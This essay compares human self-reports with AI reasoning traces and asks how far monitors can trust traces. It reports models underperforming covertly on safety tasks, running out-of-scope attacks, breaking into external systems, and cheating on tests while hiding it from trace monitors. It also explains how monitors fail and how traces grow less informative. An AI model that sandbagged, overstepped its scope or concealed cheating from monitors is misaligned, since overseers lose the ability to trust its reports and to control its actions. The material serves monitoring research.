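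The 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges, since there were about 16 for each defendant. A later preregistered experiment makes it risky to generalise from this result. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did. The 2016 result shows that judges' reasons can omit a strong influence, but not that sympathy usually decides cases.

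Judges may also omit an influence because the rules don't allow them to cite it. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2018) studied judges in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In past surveys, most Chinese judges had said that precedent played at most a marginal role. But in the experiment, precedent seemed to have a significant influence on the judges' decisions, and they rarely mentioned it in their reasons. They also typically opened the precedents before the statutes and spent longer reading them. This reading record was better evidence of how they worked than their written reasons.

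Written judgments are still valuable because an appeal court can decide whether the stated reasons justify the outcome under the law, and reverse the judgment if they don't, without knowing what really moved the judge. Lawyers also use judgments to work out how to argue later cases. These are productive uses of testimony, so they count in favour of the second premise. But they concern whether reasons justify a decision, while a monitor is trying to find out what caused an AI's behaviour.

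### When an eyewitness's confidence means something

Mistaken testimony about events has also helped convict innocent people. Between 1989 and 2016, DNA tests overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, say that the large majority of these witnesses were sincere.

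Jennifer Thompson told a jury in 1985 that she was certain Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When Thompson first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then told her things that confirmed her choice, and her confidence grew. Writing in 2000, she remembered having been completely sure from the start.

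Because of cases like this, several American courts have told jurors to give little weight to a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells argue that this goes too far. They say that confidence is informative if the police record it at the first identification and follow five rules:

- The lineup contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is a "filler", someone the police know to be innocent.
- The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers.
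- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect.
- The witness states their confidence immediately.

In most of the experiments that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, people watched a staged crime and then looked at a lineup. Usually half of the lineups contained the culprit, so a witness who picked a suspect at random would have been right 50% of the time. In 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale, suspects picked with confidence of 0 to 20 were guilty 63.7% of the time. At 90 to 100, the figure was 97.1%, and it was at least 94.2% in every experiment.

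Earlier researchers had missed much of this because they summarised the relationship between confidence and accuracy as a correlation. In three older experiments, the correlation averaged 0.37, which sounds weak, but accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest confidence to 97.0% at the highest.

Accuracy in real cases also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. If only a quarter of lineups contained the culprit, and witnesses otherwise behaved as they did in the experiments, accuracy would fall from 97.1% to about 92% for confident witnesses and from 63.7% to about 37% for uncertain ones. Confidence still seems to be useful outside the laboratory. KPBS, a public broadcaster, reported on a study of 348 photo lineups that the Houston police ran in 2013, in which witnesses who were more confident at first were more accurate.

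A witness's confidence is a much weaker sign of accuracy when the police break the rules. A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" has a large effect on mistaken witnesses, raising their confidence by about one standard deviation. It raises accurate witnesses' confidence by less, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Most witnesses say the remark did not influence them, but it affects them as much as it affects those who admit it might have. Witnesses are therefore unreliable about what affected their judgment, even when they can be reliable about a face.

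Wixted and Wells compare a lineup without fillers to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answers. Fillers allow the police to detect some of a witness's mistakes. When someone asks a manager why Ward got the job, none of the reasons the manager could take from Ward's CV is known in advance to be wrong, so any plausible one will be accepted.

### Which safeguards do the work

Institutions have several ways of making fallible testimony useful, and almost all of them work better for events than for reasons.

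| Safeguard | Testimony about an event | Testimony about one's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | DNA, camera footage, phone records | The person's decisions in similar cases |
| Independent witnesses | Other people who were there | Nobody else can observe the reasoning |
| Cross-examination | Can expose conflicts with known facts | Can expose inconsistency, but also invites new explanations |
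| Penalties for lying | Deter lies but not honest mistakes | The same, and a lie is much harder to prove |
| Records | The witness's first statement | Notes and files from the time of the decision |

Checking testimony against other evidence seems to help institutions most. DNA evidence revealed that Thompson was mistaken, and comparisons with other jurors revealed what the prosecutors were doing in *Miller-El*. Neither discovery came from more skillful questioning. Cross-examination can even do harm. Wixted and Wells cite experiments in which witnesses became more confident after preparing for it.

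Additional witnesses help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two witnesses each have a 10% chance of picking a particular innocent man. If they err independently, the chance that both pick him is 1%. If an officer gave both of them the same hint, it could be as high as 10%. Two copies of the same language model have learned from the same data, so their agreement is more like that of two witnesses given the same hint.

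Penalties for lying do not deter someone who sincerely believes a false account. They are useful mainly because they make it reasonable to assume a witness is at least trying to tell the truth. A model that writes a misleading trace faces no comparable penalty.

A reasoning trace does better as a record because, like a witness's statement at the lineup, it exists before later questions can influence it. It can contain claims about both events and reasons. If an AI agent writes that it has deleted a file, the computer's logs can confirm it. An overseer should expect much more difficulty checking a claim about reasons, such as that the agent chose Ward because of the larger payrolls. The Chinese experiment also suggests recording which documents a model opens, because that record doesn't depend on what the model mentions.

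### Whether trust has to be earned

Nobody can check every report, so institutions also need a policy for the ones they leave unchecked. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener should trust unchecked reports by default.

David Hume held that people trust testimony because experience has taught them that it usually matches the facts. In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady replied that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what they believe on other people's word. Anyone who relies on other people's checks is relying on testimony again, so Hume's justification is circular. Coady concluded that trust in testimony is as basic as trust in memory or perception, and that a listener may believe what they hear unless they have a particular reason to doubt it.

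Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), rejected this general permission to believe. She argued that a listener must assess whether the speaker is sincere and knows about the subject. The listener has to be alert enough to notice any signs of dishonesty or incompetence, which Fricker called "monitoring". This doesn't require an investigation, or even conscious thought. She allowed listeners to assume that speakers are competent on simple matters, such as what they can plainly see, because common sense about people supports the assumption.

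The disagreement between Coady and Fricker makes little difference to how anyone should treat a person's account of their own reasons. Coady would trust testimony by default, but not when there is a particular reason for doubt, and the experiments on confabulation and jury selection provide one for this kind of account. Fricker would say that people are not competent enough on the subject to be believed without checking.

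The two views differ more for models. On Coady's view, a developer might trust a trace on any subject where no test has found a problem, whereas on Fricker's the developer must first be able to recognise a bad trace. Experience with people doesn't teach anyone to do that with a new model, and a false trace may contain no signs of dishonesty or confusion. Fricker's view therefore seems the better guide, although developers can only partly meet its requirement at present.

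### A double standard for algorithms

Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics ask too much of AI. They pointed out that human judgment depends heavily on intuition and unstated hunches, and that people easily invent reasons afterwards.

In a later paper, Zerilli proposed a more exact standard: an explanation of an algorithm's decision is good enough if it lets people predict the algorithm's behaviour at least as accurately as human explanations let them predict human behaviour. Zerilli saw no basis for thinking that a machine's stated reasons would do worse. The proposal is useful because researchers can test it.

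Günther and Kasirzadeh replied that a double standard is justified in two kinds of situation and that this bears directly on automated transport. Another philosopher, Jocelyn Maclure, objected that people make decisions within institutions, whose norms and checks can make up for individual limitations.

The courtroom evidence supports Maclure up to a point. A confabulating manager who has to answer to a tribunal should be compared with a model whose decisions face similar checks, while a manager who answers to nobody should not. The evidence also weakens the charge of a double standard. US courts don't have to accept a lawyer's sincere explanation for a jury strike, and they compare the explanation with the lawyer's other strikes when they can. Asking a developer to check a model's explanations against its other decisions applies the standard that already exists for people.

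The studies of jury selection suggest that those checks often fail, and a company could reasonably prefer an algorithm with good checks to a manager with weak ones.

### Reasons as commitments

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) defends human explanations even if they are untrue when given, arguing that giving a reason is partly a commitment to act on it in future. Philosophers call this "mindshaping" because speakers shape their own minds to fit what they said.

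Suppose the payroll manager tells a colleague that Ward got the job because of experience with larger payrolls. The colleague then expects the manager to value that experience, and may complain about the inconsistency if the manager rejects a more experienced applicant next month. The manager gives that experience more weight next time, both to avoid the complaint and because people learn from childhood to match their actions to their words. The explanation therefore helps predict the manager's later decisions, even though it was false about why Ward was hired.

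Peters contrasts this with the explanation tools that were common in 2022. One of these, LIME, makes small changes to an AI system's input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. The tool has no influence on the system. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a tool that attributes the predictions to age because the two are correlated in the records. That explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a person who gave age as their reason would tend to start using age.

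Peters argues that an expert's intuition can rest on good reasons that the expert cannot state. A doctor may be unable to say why a diagnosis seems right, but the intuition may come from rules that the doctor learned deliberately and then practised until they became automatic. Peters accepts that training can also make stereotypes automatic.

An AI explanation phrased as a human reason may earn trust it doesn't deserve. People who hear "because of your work experience" will assume that the speaker will stick to that reason. Peters wants developers to warn them that this assumption is false of AI, though the warning could also make people distrust accurate systems.

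Some experiments support the human half of this argument with evidence that a confabulated reason can change what someone does next. Peters cites follow-ups to the choice blindness studies in which participants chose between the same faces again and tended to pick the one they had given reasons for, even though they had originally rejected it. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people received false feedback about their own political opinions, and many defended views they had not expressed. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the false opinion.

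Peters also argues, much less convincingly, that people must usually live up to their reasons, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. In *Miller-El*, the inconsistency showed only when someone compared the jurors' answers side by side, and most employers never make such a comparison. The lack of accusations may therefore just mean that nobody checked. People can also live up to their stated reasons while a hidden influence still affects their decisions. The manager could reliably prefer applicants with more payroll experience and still let sailing decide between two who have the same amount.

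The argument about machines needs some revision for language models. In a reasoning model, the same system makes the decision and writes the explanation, and the text can affect what it does next. If the hiring model writes that payroll experience matters most, and the company then asks about a second pair of applicants in the same conversation, that sentence is part of the model's input and may affect its answer. Writing the sentence does not change the model itself, so a new conversation starts without it unless someone has saved it and puts it back. A company could give the model a record of its earlier reasons each time, but it would have to test whether the model followed them.

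Even without any commitment, an explanation may predict behaviour. In 2022, Peters knew of no study that had compared how accurately human and AI explanations do this. Researchers have since tested models, but without comparing them with humans. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues asked whether people could use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Explanations from models including GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and the more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

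Later results are more encouraging. Harry Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), found that explanations from newer models helped an observer predict how those models would answer altered questions. They helped more than explanations written by other models, although some were seriously misleading. Plunkett and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's reports matched its choices moderately well, even though the reports came from separate conversations and can't have influenced those choices.

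So a model's explanation can pass a version of Zerilli's test without binding the model to anything. A manager who has promised to value payroll experience, by contrast, has some reason to keep doing so even if the job title or the boss changes. A company that replaces its hiring model has no such promise to rely on, so it has to test the new model's explanations from scratch.

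## What reading and rerunning every trace adds

A company can rerun its hiring model on the same files with one line changed and read the trace behind every recommendation, which no tribunal can do with a manager. Neither method requires traces to be more candid than a person's explanations, so the two might make up for some of what traces leave out.

### Running the decision again

Suppose an auditor suspects that the sailing line in Ward's CV influences the model. Because the model's answers vary, the auditor runs the original files 200 times, and the model picks Ward in 130 runs (65%). After the auditor deletes the line, the model picks Ward in 90 of 200 runs (45%). The gap of 20 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The line accounts for at least 20 of every 65 recommendations of Ward (about 31%), by the same subtraction that hint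 experiments use. The auditor can work this out even if none of the 400 traces mentions sailing.

Deleting the line also shortens the CV and leaves Ward with no interests listed, so a careful auditor would try other changes. They would replace sailing with five-a-side football to test whether any hobby has the same effect, and move the line to Price's CV to test whether it helps whichever applicant has it.

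Nobody can do this with the manager, who remembers the first reading. Sommers and Norton instead gave different people different versions of their two jurors, which showed that race influenced the group but not which participants it influenced. The same model can be given both versions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that testing algorithms this way could make discrimination easier to detect.

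Even so, rerunning doesn't fully explain a single recommendation. As in the hint experiments, the auditor can't tell which of the runs that chose Ward depended on the sailing line. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the model always choose the most likely next token, so that its answers hardly vary. Guan, Wang and colleagues say in *Monitoring Monitorability* that earlier hint experiments typically did this. But the auditor wants to know about the deployed model, whose answers usually do vary.

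OpenAI's researchers recently used this kind of comparison to find an influence that traces mostly left out. They had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. They then built two matched versions of each coding task, one presented as safety research and the other as work on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

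In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account and adds that the traces did often contain a weaker sign, a brief expression of ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The comparison established that the safety framing mattered, but didn't establish why.

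All of this evidence comes from rerunning the model, and the auditor would have found the same 65% and 45% if the model had written only a name. Rerunning is therefore a good reason to think that AI decisions are easier to investigate than human ones, but it doesn't support believing the traces.

Rerunning also depends on someone suspecting the right thing. An auditor with no suspicions could delete each of 40 lines in turn, but at 200 runs per line this would take 8,000 runs, and at the usual 5% significance level about two lines with no effect would seem influential by chance. Deleting one line at a time could also miss lines that have the same effect. If Ward's CV also mentioned a rowing club, and either line alone was enough to make the model favor Ward, deleting only one would change nothing.

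### Testing an excuse found in a trace

Traces can help an auditor decide what to test. If even one trace includes a remark that the directors would get on with a sailor, the auditor knows which line to delete.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combined the two kinds of evidence when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A log of its actions would show a request, a reply and an attack, which could pass for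 a misunderstanding, but the trace makes that explanation harder to accept.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the traces sometimes showed the model reasoning that an action was out of scope and going ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI tested the second excuse by rewriting the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of scope, then rerunning the test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that complete attacks became much rarer but still happened occasionally. The rerun therefore showed that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

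According to AISI, the main weakness of these results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. Reruns of an AI agent's work generally have this problem, because an investigator usually has to recreate the situation artificially. Reruns also come too late to stop a harmful action. Stopping one requires reading the agent's output while it works.

### Reading at scale

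A court hears a few witnesses about a few events, while OpenAI, according to Financial Express, checked GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Reading every trace catches rare remarks. If a comment about sailing appears in one trace in 50, a thousand traces should contain about 20 such comments, but an auditor who samples ten traces will probably see none.

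People can't read this much text either, so another model usually reads it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one leading AI agent monitors another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning.

A low number of flags from a monitor can be hard to interpret. In the 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but OpenAI also found that its traces are harder to monitor.

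A company that can read every trace may not do so, or may not do so in time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other developers and testers disclosed similar incidents over the following weeks. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, detection took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some.

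In a later incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is much faster than the several days in the earlier incident. But it is weaker evidence for traces, because Mint credits the monitoring system as a whole, and a monitor could notice a model reaching a chatbot without reading any of its reasoning. The delay between the alert and the stop also shows that an alert helps only once someone acts on it.

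### Traces, actions or both

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested what traces add by comparing three kinds of monitor on the same agents. One kind saw only the trace, another saw only the actions (the agent's tool use, the results and its final answer), and the third saw everything.

They scored each monitor by multiplying its recall, the share of true cases it flagged, by the share of innocent cases it correctly left alone:

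score = recall × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, because it also flags every innocent case. A monitor that flags cases by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Unlike some common measures, this score doesn't change just because misbehaviour is more common in one model than in another, so it allows a fair comparison between them.

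The tests needed cases where the researchers knew the right answer without relying on the trace. In one, the agent received a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, so if its program passed the checks, it must have cheated. In another, which resembled the hiring case, the researchers gave a model stored notes about a user, with or without a detail such as gender, and asked for advice on subjects like money or fitness. The monitor then judged whether the detail had influenced the advice. The researchers told the monitor that the notes included the detail even when they didn't, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its instructions.

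Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions had middling scores. Monitors that saw only the trace did significantly better, although they never saw what the agent had done, and monitors that saw everything did best. Longer traces generally made monitoring easier. More time to think helped monitors more when they could read the trace.

The averages hide some bad failures. One test checked whether models sided with the user when judging real quarrels that people had described online. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability on that test. In another test, the agent's tools failed, and monitors missed real cases where it claimed to have finished anyway. A model needs no reasoning to make that kind of false claim or to side with the user. These failures fit the earlier evidence that traces reveal plans better than preferences, and they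 suggest that a monitor would struggle with the sailing line even if it read every trace.

The researchers could also question a model after it had finished, with its original trace still in view. They asked, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, then gave the monitor both the reply and the new trace the model wrote before replying. This improved detection, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The reply alone helped less, so the models revealed more in the new traces than in their replies. An investigator who questions the manager gets only the reply. Direct questions can produce false confessions, as they did in the studies of both people and models, but the scoring penalises false alarms, so a monitor could not have improved its score simply by flagging more cases.

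All the monitors were OpenAI models, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the traces of other OpenAI models easier for the monitors to read. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces of the models compared, but was relatively easy to monitor from its actions. The tests used models from 2025, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) has since reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

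OpenAI generally gives its own monitors everything. Guan and colleagues report anecdotally that false alarms have not been a big obstacle for the monitors that look for deception in OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Mowshowitz expects trace monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors with access to traces and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

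### Working out what agents wanted

After an incident, traces can help investigators work out why agents acted as they did, which is often unclear from the actions alone. Early reports of the Hugging Face break-in, including Transformer's, said that the agents wanted the answers to the problems in their test. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August 2026 and concluded instead that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

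An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for scoring rules might break into the same system and open some of the same files, but the two motives call for different responses. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can fix the problem, at least for that test, by storing the answers somewhere safer. Looking for scoring rules suggests that the agents were preoccupied with how they would be graded, which might affect their behaviour on tasks that have no answer key.

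METR's conclusion is about the agents' plans, the kind of thing Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report. If models can too, what an agent was trying to get is one of the better things to look for in its trace.

The weight METR's finding deserves depends partly on how independent the agents' accounts were. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If the same motive appeared in hundreds of traces, that would be weaker evidence than hundreds of separate confessions, because agents that share a board can pick up one another's explanations, as witnesses do when they talk before giving statements.

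### When the trace made the monitor worse

In an AISI test, a monitor missed more violations when it was also given the traces. OpenAI describes the test in a system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks), and Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports the result. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation during a security simulation. It failed to flag 19% of these records when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces.

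The monitor caught 81 of every 100 violations when it saw only the actions, and 49 when it also saw the traces. If it judged the same records both times, it missed at least 32 violations per 100 with the traces that it had caught without them. This is a different problem from a trace that omits an influence, because the monitor still had the evidence it needed and misclassified the violations anyway.

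The result comes from one simulation, and Exame notes that the card gives neither the number of records nor a reason the monitor got worse. If there were only a few dozen records, luck could account for part of the gap. The traces also made each record longer, which may have made the violation harder to spot. Or the monitor may have flagged fewer records overall, including fewer false alarms, in which case the missed violations overstate how much worse it became.

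Another possibility is that the traces persuaded the monitor. Suppose a monitor sees only that the hiring model recommended Ward, although Price scored higher on the company's own payroll test. The monitor flags the recommendation as odd. If it also reads three sensible paragraphs about the size of the payrolls Ward has run, it has an explanation and moves on. The explanation doesn't have to be a lie to have this effect, and it may even be a good reason to hire Ward. But the monitor has accepted an explanation from the system under investigation instead of investigating.

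In AISI's security exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that an action was out of scope but harmless. To a careful reader, this was proof that the model had recognised the limit, but a less careful reader might simply agree that the action was harmless.

Text outside the trace can also persuade monitors. Guan and colleagues found a small number of cases during training in which text in an agent's final response, apparently aimed at the model grading the agent, also misled their monitors. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors may miss a problem if most of the evidence for it is in the AI's reasoning trace.

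In response, a developer could run one monitor that sees only the actions and another that also sees the trace, and investigate whenever either raises a flag. On the records in the AISI test, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because a flag from the actions-only monitor would stand regardless of the trace. It would also produce more false alarms. Guan and colleagues also suggest combining monitors that see different information, after studying how far their mistakes overlap.

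The developer could also instruct a monitor to treat an admission in a trace as grounds for suspicion, but never to dismiss a suspicion because of an excuse, since an excuse could appear whether or not anything was wrong.

### Why copies are not independent witnesses

The monitor in the AISI test was closely related to the model it was checking. According to Exame, AISI warns of correlated failures, meaning that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Giving the same traces to another company's model could show whether this caused the missed violations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

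The hiring case shows how the same blind spot can affect both a decision and its review. Suppose the company uses a second copy of the hiring model as its auditor. The copy reads the trace alongside both CVs, including the line about sailing. If that line made Ward's payroll experience look stronger to the first copy, it will tend to do the same to the second, which will then judge the reasoning sound without any intent to cover for the first. Ten more copies would probably agree as well, and the company might mistake their agreement for ten independent opinions, even though the copies are likely to share the same bias.

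Rerunning also relies on copies, but there the similarity between them is useful. When the auditor deletes the sailing line and runs the model 200 times, the aim is to learn how this particular model behaves, and each run is another observation of it. The similarity is a defect when the auditor uses a copy to judge whether the model's reasons are any good, because the copy will tend to accept what the original accepted.

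Using another developer's model as the monitor should help somewhat, but language models learn from much the same text. How much a second monitor adds depends on how often it catches what the first one misses, and a model from a different developer may not do that often.

Outside evaluators are another partial remedy. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz lists the claims the team will examine, including whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

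## How training shapes what traces say

Second monitors and outside evaluators can only use the evidence that traces contain, and each round of training can change that evidence. Much of the training of leading models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Every attempt includes a trace, so training can change traces even if nobody intends it to.

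### Penalising bad thoughts

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first clear demonstration in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They set an unreleased model tasks that it could complete properly or by cheating, for example by subverting the tests that checked its code. A second model, GPT-4o, read the traces. According to ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent*, the traces often contained explicit references to cheating, such as "Let's hack".

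The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the model received less reward when its trace revealed cheating. At first the model cheated less, but it also learned to cheat without writing about it. A penalty like this depends on what the monitor detects, so the model can avoid it either by working honestly or by cheating silently. Silent cheating earns more reward whenever the honest solution is hard to find.

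Google later measured the same effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on traces and did not contribute to any product. Over the run, the share of cheating that the traces failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If cheating rose by that much, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned grew from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the pressure could not reach the trace, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the omissions.

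It is less clear how much pressure is needed to noticeably damage traces. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still tries to avoid grading traces because it expects that enough pressure would degrade them.

### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

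Training can change a model's reasoning traces even if the developer grades only its answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. First, the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces as well.

The second arises because the model writes its trace before its recommendation. Suppose the company penalises recommendations that mention an applicant's age. If the model writes in its trace that the team wants someone young, its recommendation is more likely to mention age. Such traces therefore earn lower rewards on average, and training makes them rarer, though the model may still prefer younger applicants. The paper also presents two remedies, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

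Developers also have a commercial reason to reward short traces, because longer ones cost more and take more time to generate. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to write less. An automatic grader scored its traces from 0 to 4, based on whether they contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and whether a person could follow it. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of graduate-level science questions had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, even though the reward had nothing to do with concealment.

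Training text can affect traces even without any reward. A model trained on documents about monitoring can learn that monitors read traces and what they look for. It may later act on this even when its instructions don't mention a monitor. Anwar and colleagues list synthetic documents, which developers generate to teach a model something, among the causes of degraded traces. Ordinary papers and forum posts about monitoring could plausibly have a similar effect, since they also end up in training data.

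*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make traces easier to monitor as a side effect, probably because the model settles into a narrower and more predictable range of reasoning patterns. But the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer texts during training could reduce the gains. The result is therefore less reassuring about leading models, which developers train on long and difficult work.

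*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to reconcile these findings. In its account, the effect of training depends on whether the text that earns a good score on the trace also helps the model earn a good score on the answer. If a grader rewards careful working on a sum, and careful working leads to the right total, training reinforces informative traces. For Baker and colleagues' model, the two rewards conflicted, because writing down a plan to cheat could help it pass the tests but would lose it points with the monitor. The account correctly predicted how monitorability would change in two sets of experiments, one on tracking a series of coin flips and one on planting hidden flaws in code.

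### Doing more without writing

A trace can also become less informative because the model can solve problems without it. The UK's AISI tested this on competition maths problems by making models answer immediately. For each model, it measured how long humans take on problems that the model solves 50% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems may have appeared in its training data, but even half that figure would be a large increase over Sol's.

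In OpenAI's November study of how development choices affect traces, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that lower perplexity lets models do more without a trace, as do some changes to their architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. Lowering it is the main purpose of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. So one of the most basic ways of improving a model also reduces its need to write out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

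Looping is the architectural change that has attracted the most attention. draganover cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times before writing each token. A 60-layer model that ran through its layers four times could carry out 240 dependent steps per token instead of 60, and none of the extra steps would have to appear in the trace. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert*, written just before Astra's release, that looping could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

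### The change during 2026

In March, OpenAI was optimistic about monitoring reasoning traces, after its researchers and colleagues at several universities tested whether models could control their traces on request. They gave 13 reasoning models ordinary test questions with an added instruction about the trace, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either.

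OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that current leading models followed instructions about their reasoning in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They followed instructions about their visible answers much more often, 37.8% to 69.3% of the time according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

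Training also seemed to help. In one open model, reinforcement learning reduced the model's control of its trace by more than a factor of ten. But OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Some models already had more control. The Decoder gives a score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

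By September, newer models were following such instructions much more often. The scores depend heavily on length, because a long trace gives a model more chances to break the instruction, so OpenAI compared traces of similar length. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In AISI's own version of the test, Sol succeeded 48% of the time and Astra 93%. In one example, Astra was asked for the name of an official and told to think about anything except the question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was still correct.

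These tests measure whether a model can control its trace, but a model with that ability may not use it to mislead anyone. OpenAI therefore also repeated Guan and colleagues' monitoring tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. Astra's traces were less useful to monitors than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter, sometimes almost empty, traces that left out evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces.

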